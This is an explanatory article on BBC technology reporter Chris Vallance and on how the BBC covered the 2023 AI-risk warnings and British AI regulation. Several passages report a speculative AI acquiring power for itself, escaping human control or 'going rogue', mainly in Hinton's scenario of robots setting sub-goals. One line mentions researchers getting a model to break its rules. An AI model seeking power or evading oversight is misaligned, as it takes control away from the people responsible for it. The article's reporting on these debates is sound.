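# Chris Vallance's BBC reporting on AI risk and regulation

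## Chris Vallance's career and his job at the BBC

Chris Vallance is a journalist who has reported on technology for the BBC and presents *Tech Life*, a weekly technology programme on BBC World Service radio. He has worked on BBC programmes about the internet since at least 2007, when he helped launch iPM on BBC Radio 4. In 2023 he covered public warnings that artificial intelligence might one day wipe out humanity, and then the British government's efforts to regulate the technology.

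The experts he reported on disagreed about how large the danger was, and some doubted that it existed. BBC rules barred him from telling readers which of them he believed. He and his editors did decide whom to quote, what to put first and how much room to give the harms that AI products were already causing. Readers can see those decisions in the articles but mostly can't tell what he thought.

### iPM and the search for stories online

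iPM began in the autumn of 2007 as an offshoot of PM, Radio 4's five o'clock news programme. Peter Rippon, who edited PM, described the new project as an ongoing conversation on the web with a programme attached once a week, according to *Radio 4 opens up programme content on blog*, a report on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. The team posted rough ideas on a public blog before broadcast, and Rippon promised that it would also explain why it dropped some of them. Eddie Mair presented, and Vallance gathered stories and came on air to talk about what people were posting online. At least one blogger already thought well of him. Davies (2007), in *radio radio*, recalled that Vallance had done the only enjoyable interview about Davies's book, "because he knew what a blog was".

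The programme's blog, where Allman and Vallance (2007) signed many of the early entries, shows the method. On 18 October 2007 Vallance wrote about a post by Bystander, a pseudonymous magistrate, on a serviceman who had come before the court for drink-driving. Reports suggested that the man had post-traumatic stress disorder after a tour in Iraq, and Bystander expected more such cases. Vallance asked anyone with relevant experience to write in. A week later, after doing interviews at the Virtual Worlds Forum, a London conference on online worlds such as Second Life, he asked for tips about the worlds that broadcasters had ignored.

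Vallance explained the thinking in a talk in October 2008. Charman-Anderson published notes on the talk in *Web 2.0*, but they are shorthand, so the phrasing may not be Vallance's. He argued that news organisations all chase the same agenda, and that a programme could find stories nobody else had if it reached both Radio 4's knowledgeable listeners and the many other experts who never tune in. He was wary of tokenism, where broadcasters ask people what they think and then do nothing with the answers. He also said that the blog did not replace traditional journalism.

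He gave the example of an online map that iPM put up during the credit crunch, the collapse in lending that began in 2007. About 22,000 people used it to say what the crunch meant for them. People outside London worried about fuel, while those in London worried about house and food prices. But the biggest story came from email, a slightly awkward result for crowdsourcing (collecting information from large numbers of volunteers). Emails alerted the team that heating oil had gone up far more than petrol, and that item resonated with the audience.

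The second case started with an item about apps that track people through their mobile phones. A listener then told iPM about planned changes to how police could monitor communications data, the record of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. After iPM ran the story, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, told another news programme that the changes would go a step too far, and newspapers then covered the story.

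Working in the open made it harder for iPM to keep a story to itself. When the exam board AQA dropped a Carol Ann Duffy poem about a psychopath and knife crime from an English exam, a teacher tipped off iPM, which blogged the story and passed it to BBC News Online. The Press Association news agency and the papers then picked it up. By Saturday the Guardian had a new poem from Duffy attacking the invigilator who had complained, and iPM had to rework its programme. Vallance concluded that collaborative journalists have to give their stories away, and that they benefit from doing so. He was less satisfied with how the team monitored blogs. According to the notes, there were 133 million of them, and the automated filter the team had built to follow them still left too much to read.

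In *Hijacked by the people*, a Spectator review of the first broadcast, Chisholm (2007) thought the format weaker than PM's usual reporting. Mair's team had wanted to drop an item on immigration as old news but kept it because listeners were still arguing about it. Chisholm pointed out that Mair then interviewed Enoch Powell's biographer and the head of the Fabian Society, but no bloggers. She also noted that he told Vallance, his "blogging counterpart", to shut up about the blog. Her complaint about the guests has some merit, because the audience had chosen the subject but the usual sort of expert still discussed it. By the time of the 2008 talk, Vallance could point to stronger cases. In one, an Iraqi dentist sent in recordings of his daily life, and iPM ran his account alongside interviews with a US forces spokesman and a journalist.

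### From iPM to *Tech Life*

Public records of the next dozen years of Vallance's career are sparse, and they don't establish when he left iPM or joined the BBC's technology reporters. By October 2021 he was writing explainers for the BBC News website. *Facebook's metamorphosis* covered the day's news that Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta and staked its future on the "metaverse", a three-dimensional successor to the internet. The article poses a series of questions (what is it, will it work, when will it happen) and answers most of them by citing other people. The technology writer Azeem Azhar wondered what ordinary consumers would need the metaverse for. Meta expected it to take 10 to 15 years. An analyst at the research firm Forrester doubted that the public would trust the company, and the whistleblower Frances Haugen accused it of putting growth ahead of safety, which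 Facebook denied. The article also mentions Second Life; Vallance had interviewed virtual-world enthusiasts fourteen years earlier.

In January 2023 he reported on the Online Safety Bill, the British government's plan to make websites protect users from harmful content, and on objections to it from the foundation that runs Wikipedia. His AI reporting that year came out of this general technology beat. As far as the record shows, the BBC had not hired him as an AI specialist.

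Afterwards he worked more in radio, or at least more of his radio work is on record. In early 2024 he examined voice cloning and spoke to an AI by telephone in an edition of the BBC's *Tech Life* (2024). By April the BBC's *Tech Life* (2024) credited him as presenter of an edition on space debris and the world's largest digital camera. In the BBC's *Quantum question time* (2025) he took listeners' questions into a quantum computing laboratory. Later editions of the BBC's *Tech Life* credited to him covered a study of chatbots that persuade people with false facts, the dismissal of more than a thousand outsourced tech workers in Kenya, and fears that a powerful new AI could supercharge hacking.

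Vallance still covers AI. He presented six of the eleven editions of the BBC's *Tech Life* (2026) between 15 September and 24 November 2026, and the BBC's descriptions of five of those six mention AI. One was about researchers who got a model to break its own rules and give advice on terrorist attacks. In the latest, he interviewed Gina Neff, a panellist on the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose experts publish a progress report every five years. He also still features listeners' stories, as he did on iPM. In the 10 November edition, a listener described his work as a moderator for a pornography service.

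The BBC confirms Vallance's role as a presenter in 2026, but the programme credits don't list staff positions, so it is unclear whether he is still formally a technology reporter for BBC News. Shiona McCallum, rather than Vallance, presents many editions of *Tech Life*, including the one in autumn 2025 in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for international "red lines" to protect humanity from AI.

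### What the impartiality rules ask of a reporter

The BBC's standard is "due impartiality". *Impartiality*, the second section of its Editorial Guidelines, requires the highest level of impartiality from the BBC's news and journalism, which must give due weight to events, opinion and the main strands of argument. The BBC tells staff to avoid false equivalence. They don't have to give every view equal time or treat a minority view, or one with less evidence, as equal to the others. Journalists may make judgements from evidence and may direct their scrutiny at one side.

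In another clause, the BBC promises a wide range of perspectives across its output as a whole and over an appropriate period. It doesn't require every report to be balanced, so one article can rely heavily on a single set of voices and still comply, provided that other coverage makes up for it.

Under the BBC's *Guidance* (2025) on impartiality, everyone who works for the corporation must consider whether their professional or personal conduct might damage its reputation for fairness, and audiences should not be able to tell what its journalists personally think about controversial matters. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the BBC's separate guidance on social media, the same standards apply online and offline, and people in news and current affairs carry a particular responsibility.

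These texts are newer than Vallance's best-known AI stories. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the current guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025 and replaced a 2019 edition. The 2019 edition governed his work in 2023. It also required due impartiality, so the change matters less than it might seem. Outside supervision of the website has tightened more. Since a change to the BBC's framework agreement with the government in December 2025, the media regulator Ofcom has had to write standards for the BBC's online output, including impartiality, which it sets out in its *BBC Online Material Code*.

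A news report under Vallance's name is therefore poor evidence of what he thinks. He was under instructions to keep his opinions out, and if he followed them, the report can't reveal much about his views. Other people also contributed to the work. *Tech Life* credits producers and sometimes editors, and on a news website somebody other than the reporter often writes the headline. On the old iPM blog, Vallance did write in the first person, for instance about the smashed eggs he had walked through at Halloween. Yet even there, when a London councillor complained of a threatening YouTube video after opposing a new mosque, Vallance posted interviews with the councillor and a spokesperson for the mosque's supporters, then asked readers how to keep online argument civil. He offered the view that the web can bring people together across a violent conflict, but he took no side on the mosque.

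### Reading a report for its framing

A news text reveals its framing through the choices of headline, order, sources and wording that make some parts of a story more prominent than others. Vallance gave an example in the 2008 talk. He had interviewed the inventor Clive Sinclair about computing and the internet, and Sinclair mentioned in passing that flying cars had always fascinated him. The newspapers reported the remark about flying cars, while the website Boing Boing posted the whole interview and highlighted the comments on computing. Both were accurate, but their readers came away with different ideas of what Sinclair had been talking about.

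His story about Wikipedia, *Wikipedia criticises 'harsh' new Online Safety Bill plans*, can be read in the same way. The headline gives Wikipedia's complaint and puts the loaded word in quotation marks to show that it is somebody else's. Most of what follows comes from Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation. The government replies in the ninth paragraph that the bill balances tackling harm against needless burdens on low-risk firms. A solicitor then worries about hobbyists who run small servers. The story doesn't mention until the last sub-heading that Labour and several prominent children's charities backed the tougher penalties, and it gives the trade body TechUK the last word against them.

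The paragraph count shows that a reader who stopped halfway through the article would have seen the objections to the bill and hardly any of the support for it. That order could mean Vallance sided with Wikipedia, but it is explained at least as well by the fact that news stories open with what is new, and MacKinnon's criticism was new that day.

### Extinction and present harm

A dispute over two kinds of AI risk ran through Vallance's stories. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do or could soon do, such as bias, misinformation, fraud or job loss. A person can worry about both, but people disagree about how much evidence there is for existential risk and whether attention to it comes at the expense of near-term harm. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts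 warn*, from May 2023, opens with the heads of leading AI companies, who wanted the danger ranked with pandemics and nuclear war, and then adds that "others say the fears are overblown". The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind the warning, had listed eight categories of risk. A sceptical writer in Gizmodo argued that year that all of them were awful but that, apart from weaponisation, he or she could not see how any would lead to extinction, and that those making the claim should have to spell out the steps. The usual answer is that no one can point to a track record of extinctions, and that a society which waits for a demonstrated pathway may wait too long. This makes existential risk awkward to report. Vallance's programme could find out why a thousand workers in Kenya had lost their jobs, but journalists can report human extinction only as someone's forecast, so the weight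 they give it depends very largely on who is making the forecast.

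## Three warnings in spring 2023: the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement

Over about nine weeks in spring 2023, the BBC reported three public warnings about AI. Vallance and Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, wrote the report on the second, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The authorship of the other two reports, on an open letter in March and a one-sentence statement in May, is unconfirmed, so they show how the BBC covered the subject but not necessarily how Vallance did.

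### The pause letter

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 earlier that month. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories included Elon Musk, who owned Twitter and ran Tesla, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and some researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

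The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* names the most famous signatory in its headline and counts him as an expert, although he is a businessman. Musk's name was also in almost every headline in AllSides' *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development*, which compared coverage from left- and right-leaning outlets.

According to the opening paragraph, key figures wanted training suspended "amid fears of a threat to humanity". The letter's more ordinary worries, misinformation and the automation of jobs, first appeared in the eleventh paragraph. The BBC then cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could automate millions of jobs, and added that other experts thought the effect on the labour market was very hard to predict. It then used the words "More speculatively" to introduce the letter's question about "non-human minds" that might outnumber,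 outsmart and replace people.

Those two words are the BBC's own, and with them it ranks the letter's fears by the strength of the evidence for each. The ranking is reasonable, since misinformation was already a problem in March 2023 and minds of that kind did not exist. It is slightly inconsistent, because the BBC had just reported that the effect on jobs was hard to predict, which makes mass automation speculative too. The words also appear thirteen paragraphs after the "threat to humanity" in the opening.

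Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told the BBC why he had signed the letter. He first cited the use of disinformation as a weapon against democracy, the displacement of human skills at work, and plagiarism and demotivation in education. He said later systems might pose a "more general threat to human control over our civilization", and he considered sensible precautions a small burden by comparison. In fuller remarks published by the World Economic Forum, he said the letter did not propose banning AI research. The technology was moving fast and governments slowly, he said, and a pause would let regulation catch up. The BBC article mentions regulation only at the end, where it notes that the letter called for new authorities and that Britain had ruled out a dedicated AI regulator.

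Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that the letter focused on "speculative, futuristic risk" and ignored "the version of the problem that is already harming people". The charge looks overstated next to Russell's list, which began with harms that were at least near-term. But the phrase "the version of the problem" suggests a narrower complaint, that the letter raised the right subjects but described them in their most futuristic form.

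The first two versions of the BBC article don't quote either man. News Sniffer, a site that stores successive versions of news stories, recorded the second version about two hours after the first, and the third, which includes both men, about 20 hours after that. Until then, the article included the letter, a blog post by OpenAI and some unnamed experts on the labour market, but no named person arguing for or against a pause. The phrase "More speculatively" was in the first version, so it can't have been a response to Narayanan. His objection ended up in the 18th of 27 paragraphs.

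The BBC told readers that Musk was an external adviser to the Future of Life Institute, that he had co-founded OpenAI and later criticised it, and that his car company used AI. The BBC didn't mention the Musk Foundation's donations to the institute. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the foundation was a major donor (Reuters had first called it the primary donor, but later corrected this). A reader who knew about the donations might have wondered whether the campaign served Musk's quarrel with OpenAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, found that suspicion "hilarious" and said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

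Reuters also talked to researchers whose work the letter cited. Four of the researchers behind its 12 citations objected. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, said that the letter asserted a set of priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people didn't have. She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. That is a practical difficulty for any pause, and the BBC didn't raise it. Her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised the letter on Twitter.

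The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, fits neither side of the argument between Russell and Narayanan. She argued in her research that the AI of the day could already influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats, so AI could make those threats worse without reaching human-level intelligence.

Tegmark replied that citing a paper only claims its authors' support for one sentence. That fairly answers the researchers who felt misused, but it doesn't address Mitchell's complaint about priorities. Reuters had a couple more days than the BBC to report the story, which gave the researchers time to find their names in the letter's notes.

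### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was much better qualified than Musk to judge the technology. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, in which networks of simple units learn from examples. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google. He told the BBC the same day that he could "now just speak freely" about the dangers, and the BBC based *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* on the interview.

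Kleinman and Vallance wrote that Hinton "now regretted his work". The New York Times had reported more carefully that a part of him did. Hinton, who was 75, also thought it was time to retire. He had no quarrel with Google, which he called "very responsible". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his tweet saying he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google.

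Much of Hinton's argument was about how machines learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Engineers can copy those numbers exactly, run many copies of the network on different material and then share what each copy has learned with all the others. People pass on what they know slowly, mostly in words. Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. He told the BBC that this was how chatbots could know so much more than any one person.

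Copies of a model can share what they learn, and developers rely on this in training. Hinton's word "instantly" fits training better than everyday use, because a chatbot of 2023 didn't pass on what one user had told it to every other copy. The argument also explains breadth of knowledge better than it explains intelligence. Hinton made the same distinction, saying that GPT-4 knew far more than a person but reasoned less well, and that the rate of progress worried him. The BBC explained neural networks for newcomers but didn't quote another scientist on whether the copying argument supported Hinton's conclusion.

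Hinton had told the New York Times that "bad actors" would use AI for "bad things", and the BBC asked him to elaborate. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, and the robots eventually arrive at "I need to get more power". A sub-goal is a step towards some other aim, as finding a job is a step towards paying the rent. The article doesn't explain why a robot would settle on power. The usual reasoning is that power helps with almost any aim, so a machine could come to seek it without malice or instructions to do so. Hinton's example begins with misuse by a person and ends with robots that have escaped human control and gather power for their own purposes, but a reader could easily come away thinking that the problem was Putin.

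The BBC reported that Hinton did not want development to stop. In the shorter term he expected many more benefits than risks, and he thought that if everybody in the United States stopped, China would "just get a big lead". He said he was an expert on the science, not policy, and that governments were responsible for making sure developers thought hard about how to stop AI "going rogue". He seems to have been more cautious with the New York Times. Research Live's *Geoffrey Hinton quits Google and warns of dangers of AI* summarises his view there as a call to pause further development until researchers had studied its potential impact, a position the BBC did not report. The two positions are compatible if he thought a pause was desirable but unworkable, or if he wanted to hold back only the largest new models.

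Other outlets reprinted the BBC's text, probably from successive versions as it grew, although outlets make their own cuts too. On 2 May the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ ran a short version under the same headline that quotes only Hinton and leaves out the passage about digital copies. The Saudi Gazette's version that day includes that passage and a statement from Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, but it lacks the sentence about Putin and so mentions the sub-goals without introducing them. A longer version at Citi Newsroom adds Matt Clifford, chairman of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who saw an "enormous upside" but wanted urgent investment in safety. None of the three includes Hinton's remark about not stopping.

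Nobody in the final BBC report disputes the danger. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, wanted "to take a step back", and Dean said Google was committed to a responsible approach. LeCun appears only as the co-winner of the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and the report doesn't mention that he thought such fears misplaced. The nearest thing to dissent is Hinton's view that development should continue, which appears in the 24th of 35 paragraphs.

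The last six paragraphs change tone. They begin with a useful reminder that AI also picks videos for streaming services, filters job applications and helps to diagnose disease. They then describe "the rise of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which the BBC defines as AI that "can be trained to do a number of things within a remit", with ChatGPT as the example. But AGI normally means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. ChatGPT did not do that in May 2023, as Hinton had indicated earlier in the same article.

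The mistake could mislead anyone following the story. The BBC's report on the pause letter had quoted OpenAI's warning that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI", meaning one with aims its makers didn't intend, could do grievous harm to the world. A reader of both reports might have concluded that something close to this already existed. Readers might also have wrongly thought that the government adviser Marc Warner meant ChatGPT when he called for limits on AGI soon afterwards.

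The passage ends: "Make no mistake, we are on a speeding train right now". The BBC adds that the concern is that the train will one day start building its own tracks. Development was certainly fast, as both Hinton and Clifford said, but the idea that AI might come to set its own course was a forecast, as the BBC's word "concern" makes clear. The image may also lead readers to think that someone should stop AI development, which Hinton had just said he didn't want.

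The passage reads like the commentary that BBC correspondents often contribute alongside a news story, and none of the three reprints includes it. Kleinman, as technology editor, would be the obvious author, but that is a guess. The archived article doesn't label the passage as analysis, though it has also lost its bylines and could have lost a label with them. There is no good reason to credit the train to Vallance.

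### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The BBC reported "dozens" of supporters, though hundreds signed.

This time the BBC reported as early as the fourth paragraph, before naming the company heads, that others thought the fears overblown. Further down, it wrote that coverage of the "supposed 'existential' threat" had snowballed since March. "Supposed" is a stronger qualifier than "more speculatively", since it leaves open whether there is any threat at all. The BBC may have grown more sceptical over the two months, but a simpler explanation is that by the end of May the argument was familiar and reporters already had replies to it. Narayanan's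 quotation, for instance, came from an earlier conversation with the BBC.

The BBC took four disaster scenarios from the center's website:

- Someone could turn AI into a weapon, for example by designing poisons for warfare with software meant for finding new medicines.
- False information produced by AI could unsettle society and make it harder for people to reach decisions together.
- Power over AI could collect in fewer and fewer hands, which would help regimes to enforce narrow values through surveillance and censorship.
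- People could become dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. The center called this enfeeblement.

None of the four involves a machine that seeks power for itself, the scenario Hinton had described to the BBC four weeks earlier. The first is the most obviously lethal, but even there, killing everyone would take much more than a new chemical weapon.

Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, objected that the statement gave "not a single indication" of which scenario could wipe out eight billion people. He said unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination certainly could not. His comments appeared with those of nine other academics in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office that supplies journalists with scientists' views. In the Gizmodo essay *How Could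 AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, he made an exception for weaponisation, but added that chemical weapons are already illegal and that a general sense of alarm gives people nothing to act on. He also recalled that when senators twice asked Altman for his worst-case scenario that month, Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

The statement was short on purpose. The center wanted to "open up discussion", and people who disagree about how a catastrophe might happen can still sign a single sentence. But readers can't check the reasoning, because the statement doesn't include any. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College, another of the ten, compared advanced AI to a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access, and thought it prudent to treat them as a threat unless somebody could prove them unable to eliminate humanity. This asks too much, since hardly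 anyone can prove that sort of negative. Cristianini's demand seems more reasonable to make of people who want governments to act, though a plausible mechanism ought to satisfy it, and Hinton had at least sketched one.

The BBC quoted three sceptics. LeCun, who also worked at Meta, had tweeted that AI researchers' most common reaction to these prophecies of doom was "face palming". He was describing his colleagues' views without giving an argument, and the two men who had shared his Turing Award were among the signatories. Narayanan argued that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise" and that talk of them had drawn attention away from near-term harms. His first point was about the systems of 2023 and couldn't settle what later ones might do. The point about attention, if correct, doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

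Vallance gave the most space to Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She expected AI to multiply automated decisions that are biased or unfair and that people can neither understand nor contest. She also expected misinformation to surge, "fracturing reality" and eroding public trust, and inequality to worsen for people on the wrong side of the digital divide. She said AI tools "free ride" on human experience because many are trained on text, art and music that people made. The tools' creators, she said, had moved wealth and power from the public to a handful of private companies.

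Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that nobody should treat present concerns and future risks as opposed, because work on some of today's issues could help with many of tomorrow's. Elsewhere he counted bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and said that societies could manage several at once. He answered the charge that he didn't care about present harm, but not Narayanan's worry that there wouldn't be enough attention and money for everything. The BBC quoted no example from him of work that would help with both present and future risks.

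Hendrycks was the only supporter the BBC quoted defending the statement, and he defended its priorities. No signatory explained in the article why AI might cause extinction. The article reported that eminent people feared extinction, but most of the reasoning it presented came from people who didn't share that fear.

The BBC also wrote that "many other experts" found fears of AI wiping out humanity unrealistic and a distraction. The ten experts quoted by the Science Media Centre are not a representative sample, but their comments only partly support this. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute rejected the threat outright. Most of the others did not dismiss it entirely but worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or misuse by people. Aitken also accused technology companies of talking about dangerous AI to divert attention from their own decisions, and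 Thomas advised watching for "anti-competitive special pleading". The BBC noted LeCun's job at Meta but did not mention the suspicion that the chief executives who signed had motives of their own.

The report ends with comments from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He praised AI for helping paralysed people to walk and for discovering antibiotics, and said he had met the heads of the big AI companies the week before to discuss "guardrails". He said people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and he wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", but he named no specific measure.

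The table uses the final text of each report and lists only people whose own words the BBC quoted.

| Report | Headline | First dissent | Named sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training | 18th paragraph (Narayanan); none from a named person in the first two versions | Russell, Narayanan |
| Hinton, May | AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google | None about the danger; Hinton opposes stopping development in the 24th paragraph | Hinton, Clifford, Bengio, Dean |
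| Extinction statement, May | Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn | 4th paragraph (unnamed "others"); LeCun is the first named sceptic | LeCun, Narayanan, Renieris, Hendrycks, Sunak |

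## British AI regulation and the Bletchley Park summit

The British government's March 2023 plan for AI mentioned existential risk only in passing. In May, Rishi Sunak said the government was looking carefully at that risk, and over the rest of the year ministers became much more interested in the most capable models and the worst harm they might do.

The BBC reported on the change, but it is unconfirmed whether Vallance had a byline on any of its policy stories from this period, including those about the Bletchley Park summit.

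### The white paper

In a white paper published in March 2023, the government proposed five principles for AI. Systems should be safe, secure and robust. Organisations should be open about when they use AI and able, to a suitable degree, to explain how it reaches decisions. They should treat people fairly. Somebody should be accountable for each system, and people should be able to contest harmful decisions and get redress.

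Ministers left existing regulators to apply the principles instead of creating a new one. The Information Commissioner, for instance, would deal with AI that used personal data, and the medicines regulator with software that diagnosed disease. Ministers didn't put the principles into law, though they said they might later require regulators to take account of them.

There is a good argument for leaving AI to the existing regulator in each field. The same technique can be harmless in a shopping app and dangerous in a hospital, and hospital regulators already know about hospitals. But this approach suits a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 less well, because a flaw in the model can turn up in many products at once, while each regulator sees only the products in its own field. None of the regulators had the job of checking the model itself before its release.

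Two BBC stories that June each covered the white paper in one sentence. One mentioned criticism that it failed to set up a dedicated watchdog, and the other mentioned "significant gaps". Neither story named a critic or explained the white paper's five principles.

### Marc Warner's case for limits

The BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*, from early June 2023, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of system that the white paper suited least. Marc Warner ran Faculty AI and sat on the AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government. He distinguished AGI from narrow AI, which does a specific job, such as translating text or searching for cancers in medical images. He thought governments could regulate narrow AI like existing technology, which is roughly what the white paper proposed for all AI. He said AGI was fundamentally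 new and needed different rules.

He described AGI as algorithms "aimed at being as smart or smarter than a human" across essentially every task. This was much clearer than the BBC's own definition in its report on Hinton a month earlier. The word "aimed" is useful because it would let a government regulate a laboratory that was still trying to build AGI. Rules that covered only systems already at human level would not apply until the thing Warner feared existed.

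He argued that humans hold their position on the planet mainly because of their intelligence. If they build things at least as intelligent as themselves, he said, nobody can give a good scientific justification for expecting those things to be safe. He concluded that there was a risk and that people should approach it with caution, not that the result would certainly be terrible.

A sceptic might reply, though nobody in the article does, that humans also cooperate in huge numbers and have wants of their own, and that a very clever program need not do either. I don't think this refutes Warner, who claimed only that nobody could show such systems to be safe, but it does affect how much caution his argument supports.

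Warner wanted strong transparency and audit requirements for AGI and more built-in safety technology. He said there should, at the very least, be strong limits on compute, the processing power used to train or run a system. He also saw "a strong argument" that governments might one day ban algorithms above a certain complexity or amount of compute.

The article doesn't explain why anyone would regulate AI by the compute used to train it. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, but they do know how many chips they will use and for how long, and an inspector could check this. However, compute only roughly indicates capability. As engineers find more efficient methods, models below the limit become able to do what once only models above it could, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

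Other governments soon adopted compute thresholds, but to trigger duties rather than bans. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Warner was warning about AGI and raised a ban as a possible remedy, though the headline could give the impression that he was warning about a ban. His own words on a ban come in the 17th of the article's 30 paragraphs. He added that the decision belonged to governments, not technology companies.

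The article puts two objections to Warner, both from unnamed people. The first is that concern about AGI distracts from the faults of existing technology, such as bias in recruitment or facial-recognition tools. Warner said this was like asking whether he wanted cars or aeroplanes to be safe: "I want both." That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the two aims conflict in principle, but a weaker one to Narayanan's complaint about diverted attention, because a safety agency with a fixed staff has to decide how many people work on each.

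The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave a fuller reply to the same objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which answered a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He also used aeroplanes as a comparison. He roughly estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

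Price considered the objection that a rule like this might forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a large enough disaster. He replied that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster were "very far from tiny". But sceptics dispute those probabilities, and while the figure for aviation comes from counting crashes, nobody can count human extinctions in the same way. His principle is a good reason for some people to work on existential risk, but it doesn't determine how many should, and he accepted that finite time and money force choices.

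The second objection to Warner was that too much regulation might put off investors and stifle innovation. He thought Britain could gain an advantage by encouraging safety, because "to get value out of the aeroplane, you need the engines to work". His argument is convincing for faults that customers notice, since a hospital won't want software that misreads scans. But customers have much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the risk to everybody else, and companies might well prefer a country that doesn't require it.

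Warner had a commercial interest in the question. Before setting out his arguments, the BBC reported that Faculty called itself OpenAI's only technical partner helping customers to use ChatGPT and other products safely. It also reported that he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and that Faculty had just joined other companies at a Downing Street meeting about AI rules with the technology minister, Chloe Smith. A company that helps customers use AI safely stands to gain if governments insist on safety, although limits on compute could have hurt OpenAI.

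The article is vaguer about politics. Under a sub-heading on Faculty's "political connections", it says that these had attracted scrutiny but not what they were. Faculty had worked for Vote Leave, the 2016 campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, and Warner's brother Ben had later advised Boris Johnson in Downing Street. Readers needed to know that to judge whether the connections mattered.

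### The road to Bletchley Park

About a week later the government announced that Britain would host a global AI summit in the autumn. The BBC first headlined its report "UK to host global AI 'safety measure' summit in autumn". About 13 hours later it had changed the headline to "Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West", and the report now opened with Alex Karp, head of the American software company Palantir, who had spoken to Radio 4's Today programme.

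Karp said that only people with "no products" wanted a pause. This was wrong, since Musk had signed the pause letter and his car company used AI. Karp also argued that if the West slowed down, its adversaries would carry on, and that letting them win commercially and on the battlefield was "a really bad strategy". This argument deserved attention because Hinton had made a similar point about China. The new version mentioned Palantir's latest investment in Britain but not its sales to armed forces, which might have helped readers weigh the remark about the battlefield.

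Most of the later text stayed the same and dealt with whether Britain was important enough to lead. Sunak called the country the "natural place" for the discussion. Yasmin Afina of Chatham House, a foreign affairs think tank, doubted that Britain could reconcile the European and American approaches, and pointed out that the United Nations and others had already started work. She also said that none of the most pioneering AI companies was based in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment thought Britain would struggle to match the influence of the EU and China, with their large markets, but considered it "a serious player" because of its universities and companies.

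The government had said that the summit would cover "the most significant risks" from AI. Nobody in either version discussed which risks those were.

The government gave a fuller answer in late October, when it published its assessment of the dangers. According to CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*, the assessment had three parts. The first covered what frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could do, how it might improve, and the risks of harm to society, misuse and loss of control. The second covered the security risks of generative AI. In the third, the Government Office for Science looked further ahead and found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though it noted that many experts thought one very unlikely.

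The BBC story "AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns" quoted Joseph Jarnecki, who studies cyber threats at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. In the remarks reproduced on RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, he said that criminals had struggled to imitate the tone of bureaucratic language and that AI could help them do it.

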